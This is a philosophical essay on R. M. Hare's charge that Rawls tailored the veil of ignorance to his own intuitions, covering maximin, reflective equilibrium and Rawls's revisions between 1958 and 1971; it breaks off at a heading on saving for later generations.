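# Does the veil of ignorance only repackage moral intuitions? R. M. Hare's charge against Rawls and its bearing on AI value extrapolation

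## Rawls's derivation and the method behind it

The original position is a thought experiment in which people who do not know who they are choose the principles of justice for their society. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) used it to argue for equal basic liberties and for an economy that makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. He was arguing mainly against utilitarianism, the view that the best institutions are those that produce the most satisfaction, in total or on average. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare objected in 1973 that Rawls had shaped the thought experiment until it produced the principles he already held. Judging that objection requires knowing how Rawls derived his principles and how he says he chose the starting point.

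### The choice behind the veil

Locke, Rousseau and Kant had each asked what people would agree to if they were founding a political order together. Rawls's contractors agree on something more general, the principles by which anyone may later criticise a constitution, an economy or a body of law, rather than joining a society or picking a government. The agreement is hypothetical, and Rawls asks which principles people in that situation would have reason to accept.

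Rawls calls the choosers "the parties." Each is rational in roughly the economist's sense, taking effective means to given ends, and none takes an interest in how the others fare. They need not be selfish, since a party's ends may turn out to be religious or charitable, but no party will give up his own ends for the sake of another's. The parties also feel no envy, so none would accept a loss merely to see the others lose as well. In the 1971 version they resemble heads of families, each of whom cares about somebody in the next generation. They can rely on one another to keep whatever agreement they reach.

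Rawls places the parties behind a veil of ignorance. No party knows his class or status, his talents, intelligence or strength, or his conception of the good, Rawls's phrase for a person's ends and plan of life. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says the parties also do not know whether they are averse to risk, how rich or civilised their society is, or which generation they belong to. They keep their general understanding of politics, economic theory and human psychology, and they know that their society, like any real one, has too little to satisfy every claim on it.

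Because nothing distinguishes one party from another, an argument that convinces one convinces them all. Nobody can bargain or form a faction, since nobody knows what he would be bargaining for. Rawls concludes that the agreement amounts to a choice made by one person picked at random. A reader can therefore enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles without using any fact that the veil hides.

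The parties behind the veil don't know their own ends, so Rawls has them choose on the basis of primary goods, which every rational person is presumed to want whatever else he wants. The social primary goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. Each party tries to secure as much of these as he can for himself, regardless of how much anyone else has. In a preface dated 1990, Rawls wrote that his account of primary goods had been ambiguous about whether human psychology alone makes something a primary good or whether a moral ideal of the person helps to do so. He resolved this in favor of the moral ideal, defining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens.

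The parties choose from a short list that Rawls gives them, drawn mostly from the history of moral philosophy. They compare the entries in pairs until they agree on one. The list includes total and average utilitarianism, perfectionism (on which society should promote human excellence), several mixtures, and the two principles that Rawls favours. He calls this method unsatisfactory and grants that a different list would generally need a different argument.

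The first of Rawls's two principles gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties that are compatible with the same liberties for everyone else. These include the right to vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second principle governs inequalities of wealth and authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* summarises its developed version as requiring fair equality of opportunity, and requiring economic inequalities to leave the least advantaged better off than any alternative economic system would. This last requirement is the difference principle.

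The difference principle can select a different economy from a rule of maximising average income. A society of two equally large groups, for example, might have three possible economies. The first gives everybody 10 units of income. The second gives the poorer group 12 and the richer group 30, and the third gives them 11 and 60. The difference principle selects the second economy, because the poorer group does best there. The averaging rule selects the third, where the average is 35.5, compared with 21 in the second.

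Rawls ranks the liberties ahead of the economic principle. His two principles therefore forbid people to give up certain political rights for a large economic return, even if their votes would have changed little.

### The argument for maximin

Rawls first gives an intuitive argument for why self-interested parties would choose this over the highest average. A party who cannot single himself out cannot reasonably expect more than an equal share and has no reason to accept less, so he starts from equality. But he would be shortsighted to refuse an inequality that improved everyone's position, for instance by paying for training or rewarding effort. Since he feels no envy, he would not object to the larger shares it gives others.

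The more systematic argument compares the two principles with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls says that a person would choose his two principles for a society in which an enemy was going to assign him his place. The parties do not believe that they have such an enemy. The comparison only shows what kind of caution the principles express. He illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

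| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst results of the three decisions are, in order, a loss of $700, a loss of $800 and a gain of $500, so maximin selects the third. Someone who thought the three circumstances equally likely would also select it, because it has the highest average. But if the third circumstance has a probability of 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the expected gains are $970, $1,110 and $750, so the second decision has the highest and the maximin choice the lowest. A chooser who knew those odds would need a special reason to follow maximin.

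Rawls agrees that maximin is a poor rule in general. He thinks it plausible when the chooser cannot estimate the odds, cares little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes he could hardly accept. The original position, he argues, has all of these features to a very high degree. The veil removes nearly all basis for estimating probabilities. The two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and parties who rank liberty first would not gamble it for money. As an example of unacceptable outcomes, Rawls cites the claim that under some conditions utilitarianism would justify serious infringements of liberty, if not slavery or serfdom, though he does not try to show that such conditions are likely.

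The argument supports some parts of the conclusion more strongly than others. In the 1990 preface, Rawls called the case for the difference principle "less evident" than the case for the liberties and fair opportunity, and thought it unlikely ever to have the same force.

### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

Rawls derives the two principles from the parties' situation. He must also justify setting up that situation as he does, and for this he draws on moral judgments that people already make.

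Rawls admits only considered judgments, which a person makes calmly and with confidence, without an obvious source of bias. He had worked on the idea twenty years earlier, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). There he required, among other things, that the judge have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, look into the facts first, and feel certain, and that other competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases. He also required that the judge not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. Otherwise a philosopher could test a principle against judgments it had produced, and it would always pass.

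The 1971 standard is looser. Rawls discards judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The judgments he keeps include the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, which he treats as provisional fixed points that any conception of justice must fit. He thinks people are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority, so he looks to the principles for guidance there.

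When a principle and a considered judgment conflict, either may give way. Joel Feinberg (1972), in *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, a review of Rawls's book, borrows a case from William James in which the principle gives way. Millions of people can live in permanent happiness on condition that one lost soul, far away, endures lifelong, lonely torture. A principle of maximising total happiness recommends the bargain. Feinberg expects most people to refuse it, and anyone who refuses with confidence has reason to amend the principle, say by limiting what society may do to one person for the benefit of others. He also imagines an amendment that fails, in which a utilitarian replies that each soul has infinite value, so the happiness of millions cannot outweigh the suffering of one. This makes the two sides equal, so accepting the bargain wrongly becomes a matter of indifference.

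Now suppose that a gifted surgeon judges that she deserves a high income simply because she is gifted. She then considers the principle that nobody should gain or lose by natural luck alone, and finds it hard to reject. She also notices that her original judgment favoured people like her. So she revises it to fit the principle, and now thinks surgeons should earn more only where the higher pay attracts and trains people whose work benefits everyone. Rawls expects such changes especially when a person finds an explanation that undermines her confidence in her original judgment.

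A person who continues in this way until her principles and judgments agree has reached reflective equilibrium. Rawls compares the work to that of a linguist, who looks for rules that reproduce a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. It differs from physics in that people can change their moral judgments to suit a more attractive theory, whereas an astronomer cannot change the motions of the planets. Rawls wants to do more than tidy up the opinions someone starts with. Ideally, a person would consider every plausible conception of justice and the arguments for each, which might change her views radically. Since nobody can do that, he compares a few traditional conceptions. He also leaves aside whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. For the purposes of the book, he writes, "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count."

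### Two descriptions of the same work

In some passages Rawls presents his argument as a deduction. He calls the theory of justice "a part, perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice". When he says that the parties would adopt the two principles, he would like to show that no other choice is consistent with the full description of their situation, not to predict how real people would behave. He thinks the argument should in the end be strictly deductive, "a kind of moral geometry", although he admits that his own reasoning falls far short of this and relies on intuition throughout. Feinberg opened his review by putting the remarks about rational choice and geometry together, as evidence of how thoroughly rationalistic the book was.

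Rawls also discusses where the premises of the geometry come from. He grants that philosophers can describe the initial choice in many ways, and that different descriptions lead to different principles. He even conjectures that for each traditional conception of justice, including both forms of utilitarianism, there is some initial situation in which the parties would prefer it. He calls the description he thinks philosophically best "the original position."

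Rawls works "from both ends" to find that description. He starts with weak conditions that most people share, such as that nobody should be able to tailor principles to his own case, and sees what follows. If these are too weak to yield significant principles, he looks for further premises that are equally reasonable. If the resulting principles conflict with considered judgments, he can revise the judgments or change the description of the choice. Reflective equilibrium therefore covers the choice situation as well as the principles. Rawls says so openly when he discusses the veil: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He gives a moral reason in the surrounding sentences, arguing that a fair agreement requires the parties to stand as equals, and that arbitrary advantages would bias the result if they knew particular facts about themselves. He also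 says that he has defined the original position so that the maximin rule applies there.

On this second description, the argument has no self-evident axioms. Rawls holds that "the mutual support of many considerations" justifies a conception of justice, and that a hypothetical agreement matters to real people because they already accept its conditions, or could be persuaded to by philosophical reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the original position as a way to discover what people's own convictions about justice commit them to.

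The two descriptions are formally compatible. A deduction can be valid however its author arrived at the premises, and Rawls defends his premises separately. But his method sometimes lets him change the premises because he dislikes a conclusion, whereas a student of Euclid can't change the axioms because he dislikes a theorem. If Rawls used considered judgments about justice to choose how to describe the parties' situation, then the parties' choice agrees with those judgments at least partly because he set it up that way. Hare objected that the derivation therefore added nothing to the intuitions Rawls began with.

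## What Hare charged in 1973

Hare published his objection in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, a review that appeared in two parts in April and July 1973 (Burgess-Jackson, *An Annotated Bibliography* of Hare's writings). He objects generally to using shared moral opinions as evidence, and more specifically to how Rawls set up the original position.

According to *John Rawls and R. M. Hare* (Kuklick, 2022), in 1972 the editor of *The Philosophical Quarterly* asked his friend Hare to review Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Hare held one of Oxford's three chairs in philosophy and was arguably the most influential moral philosopher in the West. Rawls had published nine essays in twenty years, and his 600-page book mentioned Hare only in a few footnotes. Hare wrote about 10,000 words, which a new editor split across two issues. He called the book painful to read and thought it would probably "waste a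 great deal of a good many people's time." Most reviewers admired it. Hare had criticised it in eleven more essays by 1979, but Rawls never answered him in public, though he studied Hare's work closely and complained in the margin of one of Hare's later books that Hare seemed to think his opponents were idiots. Two large reference works on Rawls mention the review only once, in a brief footnote. Kuklick attributes Rawls's triumph partly to factors other than argument, such as his many successful students and Harvard's rise as Oxford declined. So the fact that philosophers largely forgot the review is poor evidence that anyone had answered it.

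### The argument in steps

Put in order, Hare's main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rawls checks his theory against considered judgments, his own and the reader's, and counts a disagreement as evidence against the theory.
2. Considered judgments are moral opinions. If many people share an opinion, that tells us what they think, and leaves open whether they are right.
3. So when a theory passes Rawls's check, we learn only that it fits what some people think.
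4. Rawls also fitted the original position to these judgments, and would have changed it if the parties had chosen principles that conflicted with them.
5. So the parties' choice agrees with the judgments because Rawls arranged that it should.
6. So the choice gives the principles no support beyond what the judgments already gave them, and by step 3 the judgments gave them none.

Hare's full conclusion, that Rawls has given no good argument for his principles, needs both halves of this argument, and a reader can accept one without the other. A reader who trusts considered judgments will reject step 3 but may still agree that Rawls arranged the parties' choice. She would then think that the two principles are well supported but that the original position adds nothing to the case for them. A reader who distrusts considered judgments may still think that Rawls had good reasons, unconnected with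 those judgments, for designing the choice as he did.

### Agreement and truth

Rawls had remarked that he counted only the author's and the reader's views. Hare thought this reduced the question "Am I right in what I say about moral questions?" to "Do you, the reader, and I agree in what we say?", as Weissbord quotes him in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Hare called this a kind of subjectivism, a view on which the truth of a moral claim depends on what somebody thinks. He noted with some despair that Rawls still claimed objectivity for his principles. Hare wrote that as long as Rawls can find many people with whom he shares "a cosy unanimity", he and they will think that they speak for people generally and will congratulate themselves on having found the truth.

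Hare's claim here is stronger than his argument for it. A doctor who checks a diagnosis against a blood test treats the test as evidence, and nobody concludes that the patient's illness depends on the test. Rawls could say that considered judgments might likewise be evidence about justice without making anything just.

But Hare can then ask why considered judgments are good evidence. Doctors trust the blood test because they know how the illness changes the blood, and because they have checked past results against whether patients turned out to be ill. Nobody has a comparable account of how a calm and confident opinion about inheritance tax comes to match the truth about it. Rawls's conditions on considered judgments remove some known sources of error, such as fear and self-interest, but they would not remove an error that everyone in a society had absorbed from childhood. Hare's argument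 therefore supports the charge that Rawls owes his readers a reason to trust the judgments he starts from, which is more modest than the charge of subjectivism. Peter Singer and Richard Brandt raised related objections in the same decade.

Rawls lets people revise their judgments, but this does not fully answer Hare. The surgeon gives up her claim to a high income because she finds a principle about natural luck hard to reject. That principle is also something she believes, and Hare would want to know what supports it.

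Hare put the point with a question from Plato's *Republic* (533c). If a man begins his argument from something he doesn't know, and makes the middle and the end out of other things he doesn't know, "how can such a mere consensus ever turn into knowledge?" Socrates is discussing geometry and related subjects, whose practitioners reason carefully from starting points they never examine. The passage was apt because Rawls had hoped for a moral geometry. Unlike Plato's geometers, Rawls examines his starting points and is willing to change them, but Hare objects that he examines them by comparing them with other opinions.

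Hare also doubted that the opinions would agree for long. Hare (1978), in *Dialogue with R. M. Hare*, pointed to Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* defends a state that does little more than protect people and enforce their contracts. The two men had similar backgrounds but wrote books that were politically far apart, and Hare concluded that we cannot rely on people's intuitions agreeing. The example proves less than he wanted, since two philosophers may agree about most particular cases and still build opposed theories on them. His doubts were much older than either book. The Japanese army captured him in Singapore in 1942 and held him until the war ended. Kuklick quotes his later remark that examples of cultural diversity had stopped him believing in a universal moral standard that people know by intuition.

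### Grammar and morals

Hare also attacked Rawls's comparison of moral philosophy with linguistics. A writer in The New York Review of Books explained its appeal. If a few general principles fit our ordinary moral beliefs fairly well, we can use them to guide us in cases those beliefs don't settle, as we use rules of grammar when we aren't sure whether a sentence is correct.

Hare thought the comparison failed because speakers have authority over what counts as good English, but people's shared moral views don't have the same authority over what is right. If all fluent speakers of English reject the sentence "She have went home," then it is bad English, and there is no further fact about English that they could all have missed. A linguist whose rules allowed the sentence would have to change the rules. But suppose everyone in a society, after calm reflection, thinks slavery permissible. An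 observer can correctly report that its members permit slavery, but if he says that slavery is permissible there, he makes a moral claim of his own, which their agreement doesn't establish. According to Weissbord, Hare concluded that the only "moral" theories anyone can check against people's actual moral judgments are "anthropological theories" about what people in general think one ought to do.

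Hare thought fluent speakers do have authority over what words like "ought" mean and what follows from using them, but not over what anyone ought to do. Kuklick reports that Hare's first complaint in the review was that Rawls did not keep metaethics, the study of moral language and its logic, apart from moralising. Hare, who built his own theory on the logic of the moral words, thought Rawls had neglected it and so "lacked the equipment" to argue about what people ought to do.

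Hare's contrast shows that people's moral judgments lack the authority of speakers' judgments about their own grammar. Rawls never gave them that much authority, since he allowed us to revise them to fit principles. Considered judgments might still be fallible evidence, like an eyewitness's memory, but the contrast weakens the hope that principles can guide us in doubtful cases. If someone takes principles that fit people's confident opinions and extends them to a case where those people have no confident opinion, the result may only predict what they would say once they had made up their minds.

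O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls against this part of the review. He argues that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges agree on, not on intuitions as such. He holds that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that Rawls provides one. He admits that competent judges in different societies might share no judgments, in which case conflicting principles could be equally valid, each for its own society. He thinks this is unlikely and calls it a relativism that we can accept.

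The reply improves on a simple appeal to the reader's opinions because O'Neil specifies whose judgments count and why, but it doesn't answer Hare's main worry. Scientists who agree about an instrument's reading usually also have a theory of how the instrument responds to the thing it measures. O'Neil needs something similar for competent judges, who may all have learned their judgments from the same culture.

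### Where consensus belongs

Hare expected Rawls to answer that every justification has to start from some consensus, since Rawls says as much near the end of his book. Hare replied, in Weissbord's summary, that an argument should produce consensus at its end. At the start, people need to agree about the facts, the interests of those involved and logic, but not about any substantial moral question.

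Hare thought that Rawls's readers accept his conclusions because they already agreed with him at the start. For comparison, suppose two neighbours disagree about whether the council should close their street to cars. They can agree on how many cars use it, which residents would gain or lose, and which inferences are valid. If one then persuades the other, the argument has achieved something. But if they must first agree that drivers have a right to use the street, they have settled most of the question before they begin to argue.

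This describes some of Rawls's premises better than others. People on opposite sides of politics can agree, for instance, that nobody should tailor principles to his own case. The neighbours might accept that condition too and still disagree about the street. Deriving the difference principle from so weak a premise would be a real achievement. But the premise is still a moral one, so Hare's rule excludes it unless it follows from the meaning of the moral words. O'Neil replied that an appeal to moral consensus is inescapable at some point. If he is right, Hare's own theory must make such an appeal too.

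### The thickness of the veil

The rest of Hare's argument concerns the original position. He wrote that Rawls's theoretical structure was "tailored at every point to fit Rawls' intuitions", so it was no surprise that its moral consequences fitted them too. Hare added that if they did not, Rawls "would alter the theory."

The veil of ignorance illustrates what he meant. *Evaluating the Veil*, which defends Rawls's principles but revises parts of his argument, distinguishes the information the veil hides about individuals from the information it hides about society. Impartiality seems to require much less ignorance than that. Suppose a party knows that his society consists of 5 landlords and 95 tenants, and knows in detail how each of them lives, but doesn't know which of the hundred he is. He cannot write a rent law to suit himself, because he doesn't know whether he will be collecting the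 rent or paying it. Hare thought that a thin veil like this one, which hides only which person one is, was enough to make the choice impartial.

Rawls uses a thick veil, which also hides facts about the parties' society and the odds of landing in each position. This extra ignorance can change what they choose. Behind the thin veil, a party can suppose that he has a 95 percent chance of being a tenant and a 5 percent chance of being a landlord. He can then work out what each rent law would give him on average and choose the law with the highest average. If he treats every law this way, he is reasoning as an average utilitarian, and Rawls wanted the parties to reject average utilitarianism. Behind the thick veil he can't calculate these averages, because he doesn't know whether landlords make up 5 percent of his society or 50 percent. It then becomes more natural for him to compare laws by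 how well off they leave the person in the worst position.

Hare inferred that Rawls had made the veil thicker than impartiality required so that the parties would reach Rawls's own conclusion instead of utilitarianism.

The inference is plausible, but even if impartiality doesn't require a thick veil, Rawls may have other reasons for one. Nor does a thin veil lead to utilitarianism on its own. The party in the example must also treat himself as equally likely to be any of the hundred people and care only about his average result. The designer of the hypothetical choice has to fix these settings too, and a utilitarian who fixed them in order to reach utilitarianism would be open to the same charge as Rawls.

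### Tailoring, redundancy and disguise

Hare's charge conflates three claims that need different evidence. The tailoring claim is that Rawls chose the settings for their result. The redundancy claim is that the derivation supports the principles no better than Rawls's intuitions already did. The disguise claim is that the language of rational choice hides how much the result depends on moral judgment. Each can be true when the others are false, but they are easy to confuse because a person who rigs a procedure usually gains no evidence from it and usually keeps quiet about it.

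Suppose a head teacher has to award a science prize and already thinks Amira deserves it. Amira scored 70 in the exam and 90 in the laboratory, while Ben scored 90 and 75. If the two marks count equally, Ben wins by 82.5 to 80. If the exam counts for 40 per cent and the laboratory for 60, Amira wins by 82 to 81.

Suppose the head tries equal weights, sees that Ben would win, changes the weights to 40 and 60, and tells the whole staff why. A colleague then goes through ten years of school records and finds that weights of 40 and 60 have best predicted which pupils went on to do good science. The head tailored the formula for a bad reason. But the records provide an independent reason for the new weights, one that would stand even if they had favoured Ben. The formula is therefore not redundant, because it now gives the staff better grounds for choosing Amira than the head's opinion of her.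 The tailoring is not disguised either, because the head told everyone what she had done.

Another school gives its prize to whichever pupil the head rates highest. It adopted the rule openly, years before Amira and Ben arrived, and claims only that it saves time. The head rates Amira highest, so she wins. Nobody chose the rule for its result, but it is still redundant, because anyone who doubted the head's opinion of Amira has no reason to change his mind on hearing that the rule selected her.

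As an example of disguise alone, suppose the staff of the first school study the records before the exam, adopt weights of 40 and 60 because of what they find, and afterwards announce that mathematics decided the winner. They did not pick the weights to favour anybody, and the marks, unlike the head's opinion, give them evidence. But the announcement still hides their judgment that the prize should go to the pupil most likely to do good science, which arithmetic cannot supply. Somebody else might have given it to the pupil who had worked hardest.

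Of the three claims, disguise is the hardest to support if it means that Rawls concealed what he was doing, because he admitted in the book that he was aiming at a particular result. It is fairer to say that his language can mislead. A reader who remembers his remarks about rational choice and moral geometry but forgets those about adjusting the premises may think that he derived justice from self-interest and logic.

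The same admission makes it easy to show that Rawls tailored at least some settings. Hare claims more than he needs to when he says "at every point". Rawls could refute that claim by producing one setting he had chosen for another reason, but this would not help him much if his conclusion depended on settings he had changed because of the result they gave.

Redundancy is the more damaging charge, and it does not follow from tailoring. Weissbord quotes Norman Daniels, a defender of Rawls's method, who held in 1979 that a moral theory needs background theories about what persons are like or what morality is for. These must support the theory's principles on grounds partly independent of how well the principles match considered judgments. Without such support, Daniels wrote, "there seems to be no gain over the support the principles would have had" from the match alone. In the school example,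 the ten years of records provided this kind of support. To rebut the charge of redundancy, Rawls needs something similar for the settings on which his result depends.

A tuned derivation might also add something by extending confidence from clear cases, such as religious intolerance, to unclear ones, such as the distribution of wealth. If Rawls had tuned the original position only until the parties protected religious liberty, and had then found that they also chose the difference principle, a reader who trusted the judgments about liberty would have a new reason to take the difference principle seriously. This defence fails if Rawls also tuned the original position for the economic result, and his remark about making room for maximin suggests that he did.

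## What Rawls built into the choice, and why

To judge whether Rawls designed the original position to yield the difference principle, we need a list of its features and his reason for each. Rawls supplied much of the list himself. He names twelve features of the choice, gives two or three versions of each, and marks the version he adopts with an asterisk. For example, the choosers could be single individuals, heads of families or whole churches, and they could know everything about themselves, something, or almost nothing. If every combination were possible, the list would describe 31,104 different choices. Rawls thinks few of the variations have philosophical interest, because most make no moral difference.

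An independent reason for a setting would hold whichever principles the parties chose. The table below therefore notes whether each of Rawls's reasons refers to the result. This test covers only the reasons he was willing to write down, and a reason that doesn't refer to the result may still be a poor one. But Rawls was unusually candid, so his stated reasons are a good place to start.

| Setting | What Rawls chose | His stated reason | Does the reason mention the result? |
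|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's own place | None | Nobody should profit from luck in the choice of principles, or tailor them to his own case | No |
| Knowledge of the odds | None, and the parties disregard odds that rest on ignorance alone | Justice also concerns generations at different stages of development; estimates need evidence | Not here, but elsewhere he says he wants maximin to apply |
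| Attitude to risk | The parties do not know their own | Principles should not depend on anyone's taste for gambling | No |
| What the parties want | Primary goods, and above all the freedom to revise their own ends | Without wants they could not rank the options; the interest in freedom strengthens the case for the two principles | Primary goods: no. Freedom: yes |
| Concern for others | None for one another, some for descendants | A theory should assume as little goodwill as it can; without the concern for descendants nobody would save | One another: no. Descendants: yes |
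| Principles on offer | A short list, mostly traditional | Nobody can survey every possible conception of justice | No, though the two principles suggested some of the entries |
| Unanimity | Required | The agreement then reconciles everyone's interests | No |
| Finality | The parties choose once, for good | Principles of justice are the last court of appeal and must serve every generation | No |

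Most of these reasons don't appeal to the result, so Hare's "at every point" is too strong if we take Rawls at his word. But the exceptions are awkward for Rawls because they support three parts of his theory that differ from utilitarianism. He needs the parties' ignorance of the odds to argue for maximin, their interest in freedom to argue for the priority of liberty, and their concern for descendants to argue for the duty to save.

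The best evidence that Rawls cared about more than reaching his conclusion is that he gave up an argument that supported it. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle in the original position even at the risk of turning out to be a slave. In a 1963 essay, Rawls had rejected this kind of defence on the ground that the slaveholder never ran that risk. In *A Theory of Justice* he says he was wrong. His own principles also rest on an agreement that nobody ever made, so he can't demand real risks only when he wants to reject a rival principle.

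But giving it up made the settings more important. Rawls writes that he now has "no alternative but to exploit the various aspects of this initial situation" to show that the parties would reject the average principle. One aspect is how the parties treat probabilities. Suppose you draw a ball from one of two urns that hold different mixtures of black and red, and you don't know which urn it is. The mathematician Laplace would have you treat both as equally likely. Rawls has his parties disregard any estimate that rests only on this rule. He argues that they need evidence for such an important decision, and that they must be able to defend it to their descendants. He also complains that a utilitarian who gives the parties equal chances is indirectly "stipulating" the principle of utility. A utilitarian could make the same complaint about Rawls's instruction to disregard equal chances.

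Rawls's point about generations also doesn't justify as much ignorance as he imposes. He hides the state of the parties' society partly so that they choose fairly between earlier and later generations. But they could know how many people were rich and poor in each generation without knowing which generation was theirs. They would then know the odds and still be unable to favour their own time.

The interest in freedom is a plainer case. Rawls gives the parties a "highest-order interest" in being able to form and change their own aims, and says that spelling this out strengthens the case for the two principles. He argues that the parties would choose those principles over utility because only the principles are sure to protect this interest. If he had given them an equally strong interest in comfort, the same reasoning would have favoured wealth over liberty. He may have good grounds for thinking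 that people really have the interest he describes, but readers who don't already rank freedom so high will want to hear those grounds before accepting what follows.

Some settings affect the choice of principles less than they seem to. All the parties reason alike from the same information, so a majority vote would produce the same principles as a unanimous one. Rawls also requires every principle on the list to be general, universal, public, final, and able to rank conflicting claims. He openly chooses these conditions with the outcome in mind. Hare would have derived them from the meaning of moral words, but Rawls refuses to, saying that the merit of a definition depends on "the soundness of the theory that results." Yet the conditions exclude only egoism, so they don't favor his principles over utilitarianism.

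### "The desired solution"

The remark that helps Hare most comes in section 24 of the book, on the veil. Rawls has just argued that the veil simplifies matters, because parties who knew their own positions would bargain, and nobody could work out the outcome. He also wants to set up the choice "so that we get the desired solution." He then gives his moral reason, that a just agreement requires the parties to be "fairly situated".

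On the damaging reading, the desired solution is the two principles Rawls already held. He wanted the parties to choose them, found that well-informed parties would not, and took the information away. The talk of fairness in the next few sentences would then be a justification he found afterwards.

On the innocent reading, Rawls wanted a solution that does not reward people for being powerful or lucky. In the same paragraph he refers to one that does. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians who live within earshot of each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke was playing, the method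 would let him drum whenever he liked. We can see that something has gone wrong here without having any view about the difference principle.

The innocent reading fits the paragraph better. Rawls also says in section 20 that he wants to describe the choice so that the chosen principles, "whatever they turn out to be," are morally acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first conceived the original position as an account of the moral point of view on questions of justice. If so, we should expect the settings to contain moral ideas, and a moral reason for choosing a setting need not be a reason for choosing one particular set of principles.

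But that one sentence can't clear Rawls of the charge, because on the previous page he uses almost the same words with a definite answer in mind. He says there that the veil "fails to secure the desired result" on saving for later generations. The result he wants is that people should save, and he changes the parties' motives to get it. The critic should therefore put more weight on this passage than on the more famous sentence.

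### From 1958 to 1971

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, argued for an early version of the two principles without using a veil of ignorance. He imagined people who already live under established institutions and know their own interests fairly well. They look after themselves or their families, they do not envy one another, and nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. From time to time they discuss complaints about their institutions. Before hearing any complaint, they must agree on principles for judging complaints, and those principles will bind them in every later dispute.

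Knowing your own position is of limited use in these conditions. A mill owner would like a rule that favours mill owners, but the rule would still bind him if he lost the mill, so he has a reason to propose something he could accept in other circumstances. Rawls compared the result to the caution of someone designing an institution in which his enemy will assign him his place, and he used the same comparison in the book.

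Rawls defended this arrangement by explaining what its parts represent. The self-interested people represent the situations in which questions of justice arise, since a community of saints devoted to one common end would have no disputes about justice. The binding commitment represents having a morality. Rawls remarks that someone whose moral judgments always suited his interests could be suspected of having none. He gives both reasons without mentioning the two principles. He was less careful about some details, such as the condition that the people have roughly equal power. He admits that this condition is vague, but sees no reason to make it more exact "in view of the conception of justice to which the argument leads".

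But the commitment restrains only people whose position might change. A duke whose estate must by law pass to his eldest son can be fairly sure of dying a landowner, so he risks little by proposing a rule that favours landowners. A man who proposes a rule favouring men risks even less. By 1971 Rawls had put the parties behind a veil, where neither the duke nor the man could know which rule would favour him. Preventing such self-serving proposals is a good reason to add the veil, and it would be just as good a reason if the parties then chose average utility. It supports only a thin veil, though, because hiding from the duke which person he is would be enough to stop him.

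The principles changed too. The right-hand column below follows the final statement in the revised edition of the book.

| | 1958 | The book |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | An equal right to the most extensive liberty that everyone can have | An equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have |
| Weight of liberty | A presumption, which inequalities that benefit everyone can override | Ranked first; only the sake of liberty can justify limiting it, once conditions allow equal liberty |
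| Inequalities | Allowed if we can reasonably expect everyone to gain | Must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, after just saving |
| Offices | Open to all in a fair competition on merit | Open to all under fair equality of opportunity |
| Scope | Any activity with rules and roles, including those of firms, churches and teams | The basic institutions of a society |

Rawls kept the equal right to liberty and the open offices from the 1958 version, with some refinement, along with the idea that nobody should lose for the sake of someone else's larger gain. He later added the priority of liberty and the difference principle. In the three economies described earlier, two groups receive 10 units each, 12 and 30, or 11 and 60. Everyone does better in the second and third economies than under equality, so the 1958 principle permits both without ranking them. The difference principle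 requires the second because the poorer group receives more there than in the third, even though the richer group receives 30 units less.

People who knew their own positions would probably never agree to that. The poorer group would hold out for the second economy and the richer group for the third. Rawls says that the veil "makes possible a unanimous choice of a particular conception of justice", and he needed it here. His 1958 principle was loose enough that people who knew who they were could agree on it. By 1971 he had made the principle more specific and added the veil, which could produce agreement at that level of detail.

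A critic will see this history as Rawls adjusting his procedure to fit a conclusion he already held. Rawls did hold a recognisable version of his principles thirteen years before the book appeared, so he can't have first reached them through the veil. A defender will answer that two different procedures led to similar principles, and that this agreement is some evidence for them.

The defender's comparison is too generous. In 1958 Rawls claimed only that people so placed could settle on his principles, not that he had proved they would, so the earlier argument is a weak check on the later one. But the critic's story doesn't quite fit either. If Rawls had been protecting a fixed conclusion, he would not have needed to replace the principle that everyone should gain with one that is harder to defend. He seems to have changed the principles and the procedure together, which fits his account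 of reflective equilibrium. Whether that is a respectable method depends on whether there are independent reasons for the new settings.

Finality also serves a different purpose in the later version. In 1958 people had to commit themselves for the future because nothing else stopped them from tailoring the principles to suit themselves. The veil now does that, but Rawls keeps the commitment and draws another argument from it. He says that parties who choose permanently must not make promises they might be unable to keep. Someone who agrees to maximise average utility may have to give up his freedom for life so that others can be better off, and Rawls doubts that anyone could make that promise in good faith. He calls this the "strains of commitment". Rawls had a sound reason for including the commitment before he made it one of his main grounds against utilitarianism. A critic who suspects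 that he tuned the choice to get the conclusion he wanted will have trouble explaining that order.

### Saving for later generations

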